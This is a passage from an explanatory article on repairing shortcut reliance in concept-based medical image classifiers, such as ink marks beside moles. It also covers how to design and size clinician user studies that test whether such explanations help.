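| Harmless, no ink | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless, inked | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Melanoma with a veil, inked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Melanoma with streaks, no ink | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The original model raises a false alarm about the second mole and misses the melanoma in the last row. Setting the ink weight to 0 removes the false alarm. The model still misses the melanoma, because it had relied on ink and gave streaks too little weight.

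The last column shows an edit from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) that scales up the remaining positive weights until they add up to the old total. Here the deleted weight is 3 and the others sum to 3, so each is multiplied by 1 + 3/3 = 2. The model now catches the last melanoma, but the false alarm is back because the ink's effect on the veil score now adds 2.4 to the total score instead of 1.2. With a veil detector that ignored ink, the harmless inked mole would score −1.5 after either edit.

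Retraining the final step on the same pictures could make this worse. Most inked moles in the training set are melanomas, so the part of the veil score falsely caused by ink helps predict the label, and training would tend to increase the veil's weight. Ink is not on the list of concepts, so the developer has to repeat the audit's test of adding ink to clean pictures.

### When people chose what to delete

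Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method turns an existing network into a CBM by computing concept scores from vectors like TCAV's and training only a new final layer on those scores. To test edits, they trained models on pictures with a planted misleading link. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures did not. When they deleted the concept they knew was misleading from ten such models, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, or to 75.0% with rescaling. Fine-tuning the models on pictures like the test pictures reached 85.9%.

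They then asked 30 volunteers to choose the deletions for nine models. The study targeted machine-learning practitioners and researchers, not clinicians. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and marked the ones to remove. They didn't know what the planted link was and saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they took 34 seconds per model and removed between three and four concepts.

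Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, later repeated the experiment, with very different results:

| Model | Accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Accuracy, Midavaine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Random concepts deleted | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Concepts chosen by people deleted | 71.9% | 73.3% |
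| Concepts chosen using test pictures deleted ("greedy") | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 82.4% | – |

In the original study, each of the 30 participants improved their nine models on average, but only eight participants improved every model. They achieved more than 80% of the gain from greedy deletion, but only about half of the gain from fine-tuning. Furby and colleagues describe the participants as only slightly less effective than either method, which is too generous in the case of fine-tuning. The accuracy figures also cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edited models began misclassifying other images as keyboards.

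In the replication, deleting the concepts people chose lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, slightly more than deleting random ones. Deleting the concept known to be at fault left accuracy almost unchanged (86.37% before, 86.39% after). Midavaine and colleagues conclude that they could not reproduce the claim about editing, although they generally reproduced the original paper's other main claims. Furby and colleagues cite the replication as if it had confirmed the original user study, but its results contradict that study.

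The first row of the table may explain the conflict. The replication's unedited models were about as accurate as the original study's fine-tuned ones, so they probably depended much less on the planted links. If so, the replication shows that deleting concepts because they look irrelevant can make a sound model much less accurate. It doesn't show that people can't find a harmful concept, because there was little to repair. Midavaine and colleagues also report missing details and code, so the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

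Neither study says much about clinicians. As with planted trojans, anyone can tell that a cat has nothing to do with being a keyboard.

### Suppressing a direction inside the network

In an ordinary network, which has no list of concepts to delete from, the developer can remove the concept of ink by finding a vector for it, as in TCAV, and subtracting the component along that vector from each picture's activations.

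This can remove too much. In the two-number layer used earlier, the veil pictures cluster around (5, 4) and the veil vector is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the ink vector is (0.6, 0.8). A mole at the centre of the cluster has 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 units along the ink vector, and subtracting 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.28, −0.96). Its value along the veil vector drops from 6.4 to 0.45, so removing the ink also removes nearly all the evidence of a veil. Real layers have many more dimensions, which makes it easier to separate the two concepts, but Nicolson and colleagues showed that vectors become entangled when concepts occur together in the example pictures.

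*Reveal to Revise* (2023) makes this kind of correction part of a loop. The developer looks for a weakness, labels pictures that contain the artefact, and trains a concept vector that also helps locate the artefact in each picture. She then corrects the model by using the vector's direction or by retraining with a penalty on the artefact's region. She tests the corrected model on a "poisoned" test set of pictures that contain the artefact, and repeats the process until she finds no more weaknesses.

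*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the loop for medical models. It uses a concept vector to score the pictures labelled as clean, which helps the developer find artefacts that the first round of labelling missed. Inked pictures left among the "clean" examples would make the ink vector less accurate. Both papers present the loop as a technical method, and neither includes a controlled study of doctors using it.

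### Suppressing concepts in a language model

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared suppression with a random control on medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent attention. The model was Steerling-8B, a small language model with a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Of the 400 cases, one physician wrote 200 and the other 200 came from real patient messages. Three physicians decided which cases contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction.

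The main results come from the 132 hazards in the physician-written cases. Without intervention, the model flagged 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers took the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set them to one of five levels between 0 and 1. The best level was 0, which suppresses the concepts, even though higher levels would be expected to help the model flag hazards.

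| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) | Hazards flagged afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Suppress random concepts | 26 | 29 | 44 |
| Set hazard concepts to the high end of their normal range | 19 | 24 | 42 |

All three reduced the number of hazards the model flagged from the initial 47. Suppressing hazard concepts did not differ significantly from suppressing random ones (p = 0.84).

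After the random suppression, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. Its second answer therefore depended little on its first. The baseline answers were generated by randomly sampling words, so some of them would probably have changed on a second run even without the suppression.

Basu and colleagues attribute this to near-zero values in the concept layer. Concept values were below 0.01 in 99.92% of cases, and the values of the hazard concepts differed by an average of only 0.002 between hazards the model detected and those it missed. Setting such small values to zero barely changes them, so chance is an even more likely cause of the changed answers.

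The study also tested three other approaches on an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could separate hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUC 0.982), yet the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. Part of this gap arose because the scoring program missed some phrasings of urgent advice. A better program raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45% to 73%.

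Strengthening 20 hazard-related patterns in the activations changed no answers. Adding a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones worked best. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. But the researchers had derived the direction from those same cases, and the comparison counts only hazards, so a model that raised more alarms about everything would also have done well.

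Deletion may still work in an image CBM. The final step of a strict CBM receives only the concept scores, so deleting a heavily weighted concept will change some answers. The triage result is more relevant to models in which information can bypass the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a hybrid CBM of this kind. Deleting the concept known to cause the errors, with rescaling, improved the hybrid by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the strict version, perhaps because the hybrid's unnamed activations still encoded that concept. In their user study, though, the two versions improved about equally.

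Basu and colleagues intervened only while the model was running, so their results don't apply to retraining. Their random control would be just as useful for image models. A developer who deletes three concepts on a dermatologist's advice can also delete three at random and compare how many correct answers each edit loses.

### Retraining with a penalty

Deleting an unwanted concept leaves the other weights unchanged or scales them all by the same factor. A penalty lets the model adjust the other weights individually as it learns not to use the concept.

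Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, need only one rule from the expert for the whole dataset, such as never to use rulers. Apart from a term that keeps the model simple, training then minimises

answer error + λ × (change in output per unit of the unwanted concept)²

In the linear model above, the change per unit of ink is the ink weight, 3. Yan and colleagues found λ = 1,000 sufficient. At that setting, the penalty would be 9,000 for a weight of 3 but only 0.1 for a weight of 0.01, so training pushes the ink weight close to zero.

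The experiment used 3,576 skin pictures, divided into five sets. In each set, every training picture of one class had the same artefact, but the test pictures did not follow that pattern.

| Artefact and linked class | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
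| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The results for dark corners and hairs are impressive, but the gain for rulers is smaller than the variation between training runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that air pockets were only a weak shortcut, but something kept accuracy on that set near 60%, and the penalty did not fix it.

On the dark-corner pictures, deletion with rescaling in a linear final layer gave 57.2% accuracy, worse than the unrepaired network, because the edit harmed the benign class. The penalty did not work with a linear layer either (47.1%). It needed a more complex final step, such as a small neural network (83.1%) or the logic-based layer used for the results in the table. Unfortunately, a linear layer, which is a weighted sum, is also the easiest kind of final step for a doctor to read.

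No dermatologist used the system. The researchers knew which artefact was in each set and wrote the matching rule themselves, so the experiment tests what happens after somebody has correctly identified the shortcut.

In a separate test, Yan and colleagues penalized a model for using dark skin in its predictions, hoping to improve its poorer performance on dark-skinned patients. Its AUC for these patients rose from 0.579 to 0.600, not much more than the variation between runs. The training set had 2,168 pictures of dark skin and 7,755 of light skin, and a penalty can't correct that imbalance.

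Doctors can also mark which part of an image a model should use. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for images that can show several conditions at once, such as chest X-rays. A doctor sees a heat map for a condition and, if it highlights the wrong place, outlines the right one. Training then resumes with a penalty for attention that doesn't match the outline. The system ranks the images so that doctors don't have to go through them all, and engineers watch a separate dashboard for signs that the model is getting worse.

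Shi and colleagues designed the dashboard after a group discussion with five physicians and four engineers. One physician said she could spot a model's errors but had no way to fix them, which hurt her trust. An engineer recalled a project in which a model had learned wrong information because physicians used it improperly, which is a good argument for the dashboard. The researchers report that the system reduced bias and made it easier for physicians and engineers to work together.

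This is evidence that doctors can take part in repairs, but not that concept explanations help them do so. The biases come mainly from rare conditions and from conditions that often occur together. An outline could draw a model's attention away from a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, but it couldn't stop the model from using the colour of the skin inside the outline. If skin colour is a named concept, the doctor can reject it.

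### Changing the training data

If most melanomas in the training set have ink beside them and most harmless moles don't, the developer can make the exceptions count for more. Suppose there are 50 pictures of each:

| | Number of pictures | Number if ink and diagnosis were unrelated | Weight per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, inked | 45 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma, no ink | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Harmless, inked | 5 | 25 | 5 |
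| Harmless, no ink | 45 | 25 | 0.56 |

With these weights, ink no longer predicts the diagnosis. Enouen and Galhotra use this idea in their method, CBDebug. The expert only has to mark "ink" as unwanted, because the model's ink scores show which pictures contain it. Real concept scores can fall between yes and no, so CBDebug trains a classifier to distinguish the real combinations of scores and diagnoses from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that a combination is shuffled, the picture's weight is p ÷ (1 − p). For an uninked melanoma in the table, p is 25 ÷ 30, which again gives a weight of 5.

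Five pictures now count as much as 45, so if those five happen to share some other feature, the model may learn that instead. CBDebug therefore also mixes an unwanted concept into some of the pictures that fit the pattern, without changing their labels. For example, it might mix bamboo into a picture of a water bird over water.

Six computer science graduate students tried the method on models that distinguish water birds from land birds, where the background was the shortcut. They marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background each model handled worst:

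| Version | Post-hoc CBM | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same data | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with weights | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Deleted, then retrained with weights and altered pictures (CBDebug) | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deletion alone made the post-hoc CBM much worse. The model used only 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had relied more on the background than on the birds. Ordinary retraining replaced "sea", "harbor" and "lake" with other background concepts, "beach" and "water", among the five most important concepts for water birds. After CBDebug, all five were features of birds.

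The weighting clearly helped the post-hoc CBM, but results varied a lot between sessions, and even the best version got nearly half of its worst group wrong. Two students marking the same post-hoc CBM agreed on what to remove only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for the prototype model.

The medical test of CBDebug used a language model, not a human expert, to choose which concepts to remove from a skin lesion classifier. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58 on pictures chosen to expose its shortcuts, a large improvement but still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

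Weighting cannot help if the training set contains no uninked melanomas. The hospital has to collect some, for instance by photographing moles before anyone marks them. A dermatologist can say which combinations are missing, but the developer has to check where the new pictures come from. If every uninked melanoma comes from one clinic with an unusual camera, the model may learn to recognise the camera.

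Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, avoid collecting pictures by creating new training examples out of concept values. When their CBM gets a case wrong, a program searches for a small set of concept changes that would make the answer right. It adds the changed list, with the right answer, to the data for retraining the final layer. They tried this on ultrasound scans of ovarian masses and on chest X-rays:

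| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, similar to the training data | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ultrasound, different from the training data | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.0% | 59.0% |

On the second set, which has 644 scans, the gain is about eight more correct answers. One might expect small gains from this design. The program stops when the final layer gives the right answer for the changed list, so the layer already handles every new example correctly before retraining starts. The search also doesn't check whether the changes are true, so it could "repair" a missed tumour by adding a feature that the scan doesn't show.

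The evidence that the method helps with debugging consists of case studies in which changing a suspicious concept corrected a prediction. Clinical experts reviewed the ultrasound predictions and changes, but Thapa and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed. The case studies show that changing a concept can correct some errors, but not that the retrained model no longer relies on a shortcut.

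### How to judge a repair

A successful repair can lower a model's accuracy at the hospital that asked for it. Suppose ink and melanoma go together there as often as in the weighting example, and the developer tests the model separately on each kind of mole:

| Test cases | Share at this hospital | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, inked | 45% | 95% | 85% |
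| Melanoma, no ink | 5% | 55% | 75% |
| Harmless, inked | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| Harmless, no ink | 45% | 95% | 90% |
| **All cases at this hospital** | | **90.8%** | **86.5%** |
| **All cases at a hospital where the four kinds are equally common** | | **73.8%** | **82.5%** |

The results for each group show that the repaired model depends less heavily on ink and catches many more of the melanomas nobody had marked. The software could make the most difference for patients with these unmarked melanomas, since a doctor has already noticed the marked ones. Someone who looked only at this hospital's overall accuracy would miss these improvements and reject the repair.

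Enouen and Galhotra found a trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy in a model that classifies hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

The developer should also compare the two versions case by case, because averages can hide new errors. In the example, the repaired model misses ten more of every hundred inked melanomas. A dermatologist should review the cases that only the repaired model gets wrong. If these cases have something in common, the model may have picked up another shortcut, or the repair may have damaged a legitimate concept such as the veil. To measure how much the model still depends on ink, the developer can add ink to clean pictures and compare the effect on predictions before and after the repair.

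All of these tests check for a shortcut that someone has already identified. A model that has stopped relying on ink and started relying on traces of a particular camera could pass them all, so the developer also needs pictures from a hospital that supplied no data for training the model or choosing the repair. If she uses those pictures to choose among several repairs, she'll need pictures from another hospital for the final test.

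## Testing an explanation tool with the people who will use it

Only a study with clinicians can show whether the finished tool helps them, although developers can check concept scores, look for shortcuts and repair the model on their own. Anyone planning or judging such a study has to ask what task the participants did, who they were, what the comparison group saw, and what happened when the model was wrong.

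### What researchers have measured so far

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that few researchers run such studies. For medical images, Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had 10 clinicians, and only six studies covered concept explanations. The reviewers judged most of the studies to have a high risk of bias, meaning that design weaknesses could easily have distorted the results. (Their counts of 31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low add up to 52, so they may have counted one study twice.) Many of the high-risk ratings were due to small samples, because the reviewers automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

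The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection from wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates how much explanations help. It includes the study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose improvement came mostly from the prediction rather than the saliency map. A study can also be rated at low risk of bias without being relevant to clinicians. The largest of the eight low-risk studies had 118 participants who were not experts, and they make up about one in seven of the 861 people the review counts as clinicians.

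Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) did not limit their search to images, and found 82 studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They list 29 that measured trust and 27 that measured usefulness, but only two that measured reliance, meaning people's willingness to hand the task over to the machine. Only three studies examined whether explanations help people improve a model, and all three came from one project on physical rehabilitation.

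Other fields have similar problems. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. Most had no baseline or no placebo explanations to compare with, and most used participants and settings unlike those the tool was meant for.

### Choose the job first

The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* blames part of the field's trouble on its failure to establish what an explanation is supposed to do. A study needs an answer before it starts, because each job calls for its own task and its own measure:

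| Job | What participants do | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a wrong prediction | Diagnose cases with the model's help | Accuracy when the model is wrong, and when it is right |
| Correct a case | Change concept values, then diagnose | Accuracy of the final diagnosis, and of the changes |
| Discover a shared flaw | Examine a model and name any problem | Flaws correctly named, and false alarms on sound models |
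| Repair the model | Choose what to remove or retrain | Accuracy on each group of cases, against a random choice of the same size |

Researchers should commit to the main measure before they collect any data. If they measure ten outcomes, one will often look good by chance.

The measure also has to match what the organisation cares about. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated a fraud-detection experiment by Jesus and colleagues with the same three professional analysts. The original experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions and measured accuracy, and explanations seemed to help. In data from the real review queue, only 15% of transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts did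 under any condition in the new experiment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue. Approving a fraudulent order for $100 counted as a loss of $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays charges and attracts more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order counted as a loss of $80, since the customer might pay another way or never come back. Analysts could also pass doubtful transactions to a senior colleague, as they do at work. With these changes, the benefit of explanations disappeared. The explanations were feature scores such as SHAP, so the result is weak evidence about concept-based explanations, but it shows how much a conclusion can depend on the study's set-up.

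### From proxy tasks to real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three kinds, which form a ladder from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic:

| Kind of evaluation | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | A proxy that a computer can score | Oracle correction of a CBM |
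| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Telling two kinds of sparrow apart with a CBM |
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Dermatologists diagnosing moles |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider all three rungs useful. The bottom rung suits methods that are still immature, or types of model that have already been tested successfully with people. The middle rung suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. The top rung tests how well the tool serves its actual purpose. At this rung, they recommend comparing the tool's help with that of an explanation written by another person, a baseline researchers seldom include. For the mole software, this could be a colleague's list of features.

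Results from a simpler test may not hold in a more realistic one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using lay people, pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, people predicted whether the AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. In the real task, they decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that percentage, with the AI's advice. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, much as a CBM lists concepts.

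In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred the similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A developer who relied on people's preference in the real task would therefore have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task makes people study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it.

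Even studies in which dermatologists diagnose photographs differ from clinical practice, where they can touch the lesion, ask about its history and order a biopsy. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays with heat maps during routine COVID-19 care and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres. A third, Bashir and colleagues' work on fetal scans, asked clinicians how useful they found the explanations, but a realistic setting adds little if a study collects only opinions.

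### Recruit the people who will use the tool

Lay people are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts, but explanations can affect the two groups differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease in which Xu and colleagues gave explanations to lay people and primary care physicians. The lay people showed more automation bias with explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

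Results from one kind of doctor may not apply to another either. Rosenbacke and colleagues review a study by Gaube and colleagues of 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. Annotations on X-rays significantly improved the first group's accuracy (p = 0.042) but not the radiologists' (p = 0.12). These p-values don't prove that the groups differ, but a hospital buying the tool for radiologists should want results from radiologists.

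Experience matters within a profession too. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly overall but 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The rate for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A study that mixes trainees and specialists should therefore spread both evenly across its arms and report each group's results separately.

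When a tool is meant to help people find or fix a model's flaws, its users include developers, so a study of it should record how much participants know about machine learning as well as medicine. Most of the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed did not report this. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey, reports that researchers also often leave out what the interface looked like, where the study took place and how much participants were paid. All three can affect how carefully people read an explanation.

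### What each group should see

A study of a concept tool needs up to four arms, as in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues: unaided, label only, label with concepts people can read, and label with concepts they can also change. Each comparison isolates one thing:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Label only against unaided | The value of the prediction |
| Readable concepts against label only | The value of reading the explanation |
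| Editable concepts against readable concepts | The value of being able to change it |

If money is short, the label-only arm, in which experts see the model's predictions without explanations, is the one to keep. Without it, readers can think an explanation is more helpful or more harmful than it is. For example, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can backfire, citing a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. But clinicians who saw the same model's predictions without explanations did no better, so the harm came from the predictions.

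A fifth arm could show a placebo, such as the concept list from another patient with the same predicted diagnosis. If people do as well with the placebo as with the real list, the content of the list isn't what helps them. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts two kinds of placebo, one listing random features of the transaction and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on its time stamp:

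| What analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Transaction and model's score | 8.9% | 51 s |
| The same, with a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56 s |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s |

Lost revenue did not differ significantly between the score alone and any of the real explanations, and the placebo explanations did about as well. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could not assign different people to different conditions. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

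Random assignment avoids this. If there are too few specialists for separate groups, each can work under several conditions in random order, with different cases of similar difficulty each time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which one group of pathologists read cases first with AI and the other first without it. The benefit of the AI was about the same when the researchers analyzed only the first round, before anyone had switched, so memory of the cases probably did not account for it.

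This design doesn't work for testing whether people can discover a flaw, because a participant who has spotted the hospital tag in one model will look for it in every other model.

### Plant errors without announcing them

A good model makes few mistakes, so a study that uses ordinary cases may include too few mistakes to show whether people notice them. Researchers therefore have to include more. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions for 12 of their 40 mammograms. Bogani and colleagues' email model was 92.3% accurate in testing, but they chose the emails so that each participant saw the model get two out of ten wrong.

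One drawback of adding errors is that participants who discover that the model is often wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Bogani and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right, which makes this less likely. Researchers can also test two error rates and see whether the benefit of the explanation changes.

A test works better with a model's real mistakes than with invented ones. If someone changes a label from "benign" to "malignant" by hand but leaves the concept list unchanged, participants can spot the error from the mismatch. A real mistake comes with the explanation the model produced for it, which may be convincing. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the cases should include wrong diagnoses in which every concept is correct and correct diagnoses in which a concept is wrong, since users will encounter both.

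To test whether a tool helps people discover a shortcut, the researcher can plant one in some models and not in others, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Participants should examine both kinds without knowing which is which, and at least some of them should get no warning about shortcuts. An explanation that helps only people who were warned may still be useful to an auditor, but it won't protect a hospital that has no suspicion of a shortcut.

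All of this requires some deception, so the study should use old cases with known outcomes, never patients awaiting treatment. Researchers should also tell participants afterwards which advice was false, especially trainees, who might otherwise learn from it.

### Count right and wrong predictions separately

Suppose a model is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. One group of readers sees only its labels, and another sees its explanations too:

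| | Correct when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall | Wrong-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 76 | 8 | 84 | 40% |
| Label and explanation | 79 | 5 | 84 | 25% |

Readers with explanations accepted more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. They got three more cases right when the model was right and three more wrong when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was the same. Reporting only overall accuracy would make it look as if the explanation made no difference.

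The difference would show up in a hospital where the model performs worse, which is where doctors are supposed to catch its errors. If the model were right on only 60 cases in 100 and readers behaved as before, the label-only group would get 73 cases right and the group given explanations would get 69.

Accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong is not enough by itself either. With two possible diagnoses, a reader who always contradicts the model scores 100% on those cases and 0% on the rest. With more than two, a reader can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so the study should report both how often people rejected a wrong answer and how often they found the right one. It should also count missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies separately, because their consequences for the patient are so different.

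Researchers who want to study confirmation bias also need each participant's first opinion, but asking for it may change the result. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide before seeing the advice. If the hospital's software will show its answer straight away, at least one arm of the study should do the same.

### How many people does it take?

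The number of wrong cases usually determines how large a study must be. In Bogani and colleagues' email experiment, wrong-case accuracy was 55% with the label and 68% with readable concepts. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If every reading were independent, each arm would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ (0.68 − 0.55)² ≈ 216

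readings of cases the model got wrong. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance.

Readings by the same person are not independent, because a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. If each person reads m wrong cases and the correlation between any two of their results is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by

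1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten wrong cases each and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.45. The requirement rises to about 313 readings, or 32 readers per arm. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Wrong cases per reader | Correlation | Readings per arm | Readers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 227 | 114 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 313 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 421 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 605 | 61 |

Bogani and colleagues had about 90 people per arm and two wrong emails each, somewhat fewer than the first row requires. They chose their sample size using a simulation for a different effect, so unsurprisingly the result on wrong emails was only just significant.

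Even 32 readers per arm is probably too few. Results that barely reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, and the result used here came from lay people. If the real gain were half as large, each arm would need about 900 independent readings, or 131 readers with ten wrong cases each. Testing three pairs of arms instead of one, with a standard correction for multiple tests, would raise the original requirement of 216 independent readings per arm to about 288.

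The formula also doesn't account for readers sharing cases. If thirty-two dermatologists all read the same ten misdiagnosed moles, their results are good evidence about those ten moles but weaker evidence about the model's mistakes in general. For stronger general evidence, the researcher should give different readers different samples from a larger pool and use a statistical model that allows for variation among both readers and cases.

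If a model is 80% accurate, each reader needs 50 cases to see ten that the model gets wrong. A study with four arms would need 128 specialists and 6,400 readings, or about 107 hours of their time at a minute per reading. A study with two arms would need half as many specialists and half the time. Either design is much larger than the typical study with ten clinicians, but several hospitals could run it together.

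### Keep everyone in the analysis

Some participants will ignore the explanation or never touch the concepts. Excluding them from the analysis because they didn't really use the tool can make the tool appear to help when it doesn't.

The main analysis should compare all readers in the arms they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. Suppose that being able to edit concepts has no effect on accuracy, and that each arm has 60 keen readers, who are 86% accurate, and 30 less keen ones, who are 74% accurate. Both arms average 82%. If only the keen readers edit concepts and the researcher drops everyone else from the editing arm, that arm's average rises to 86%, while the other stays at 82%. The share of people who ignored the tool is also a useful result, since a hospital's staff will probably include such people too.

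Excluding participants for inattention can cause the same problem. In the sparrow study, most of those excluded were in the group without AI. Bogani and colleagues suspect that this group was less used to reading text on the screen and so missed the instructions hidden in it. Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before they assign participants to groups.

### What ratings can show

Questionnaires are useful early in development because they are an easy way to learn whether clinicians understand the concept names, find the screen cluttered or would be willing to use the tool, but they don't show whether the tool helps people make better decisions.

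Higher trust is harmful when the model is wrong, so it isn't a benefit in itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. One of these studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, involved 41 medical practitioners and decisions about chemotherapy. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. A study that measures trust should therefore collect ratings after individual cases and compare those for right and wrong predictions.

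People's reports about themselves can also be wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) mentions clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it anyway.

The fraud analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the model's score alone and 27% to 36% with real explanations, yet their decisions were no better. They also rated the placebo explanations much lower for quality, so they could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this made no difference to how well they detected fraud.

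Questions about a CBM's concepts should be separate from questions about its diagnosis, because a dermatologist might reasonably trust the diagnosis but think the software is bad at recognising streaks. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire combined the two kinds of question.

### Time at work and over the months

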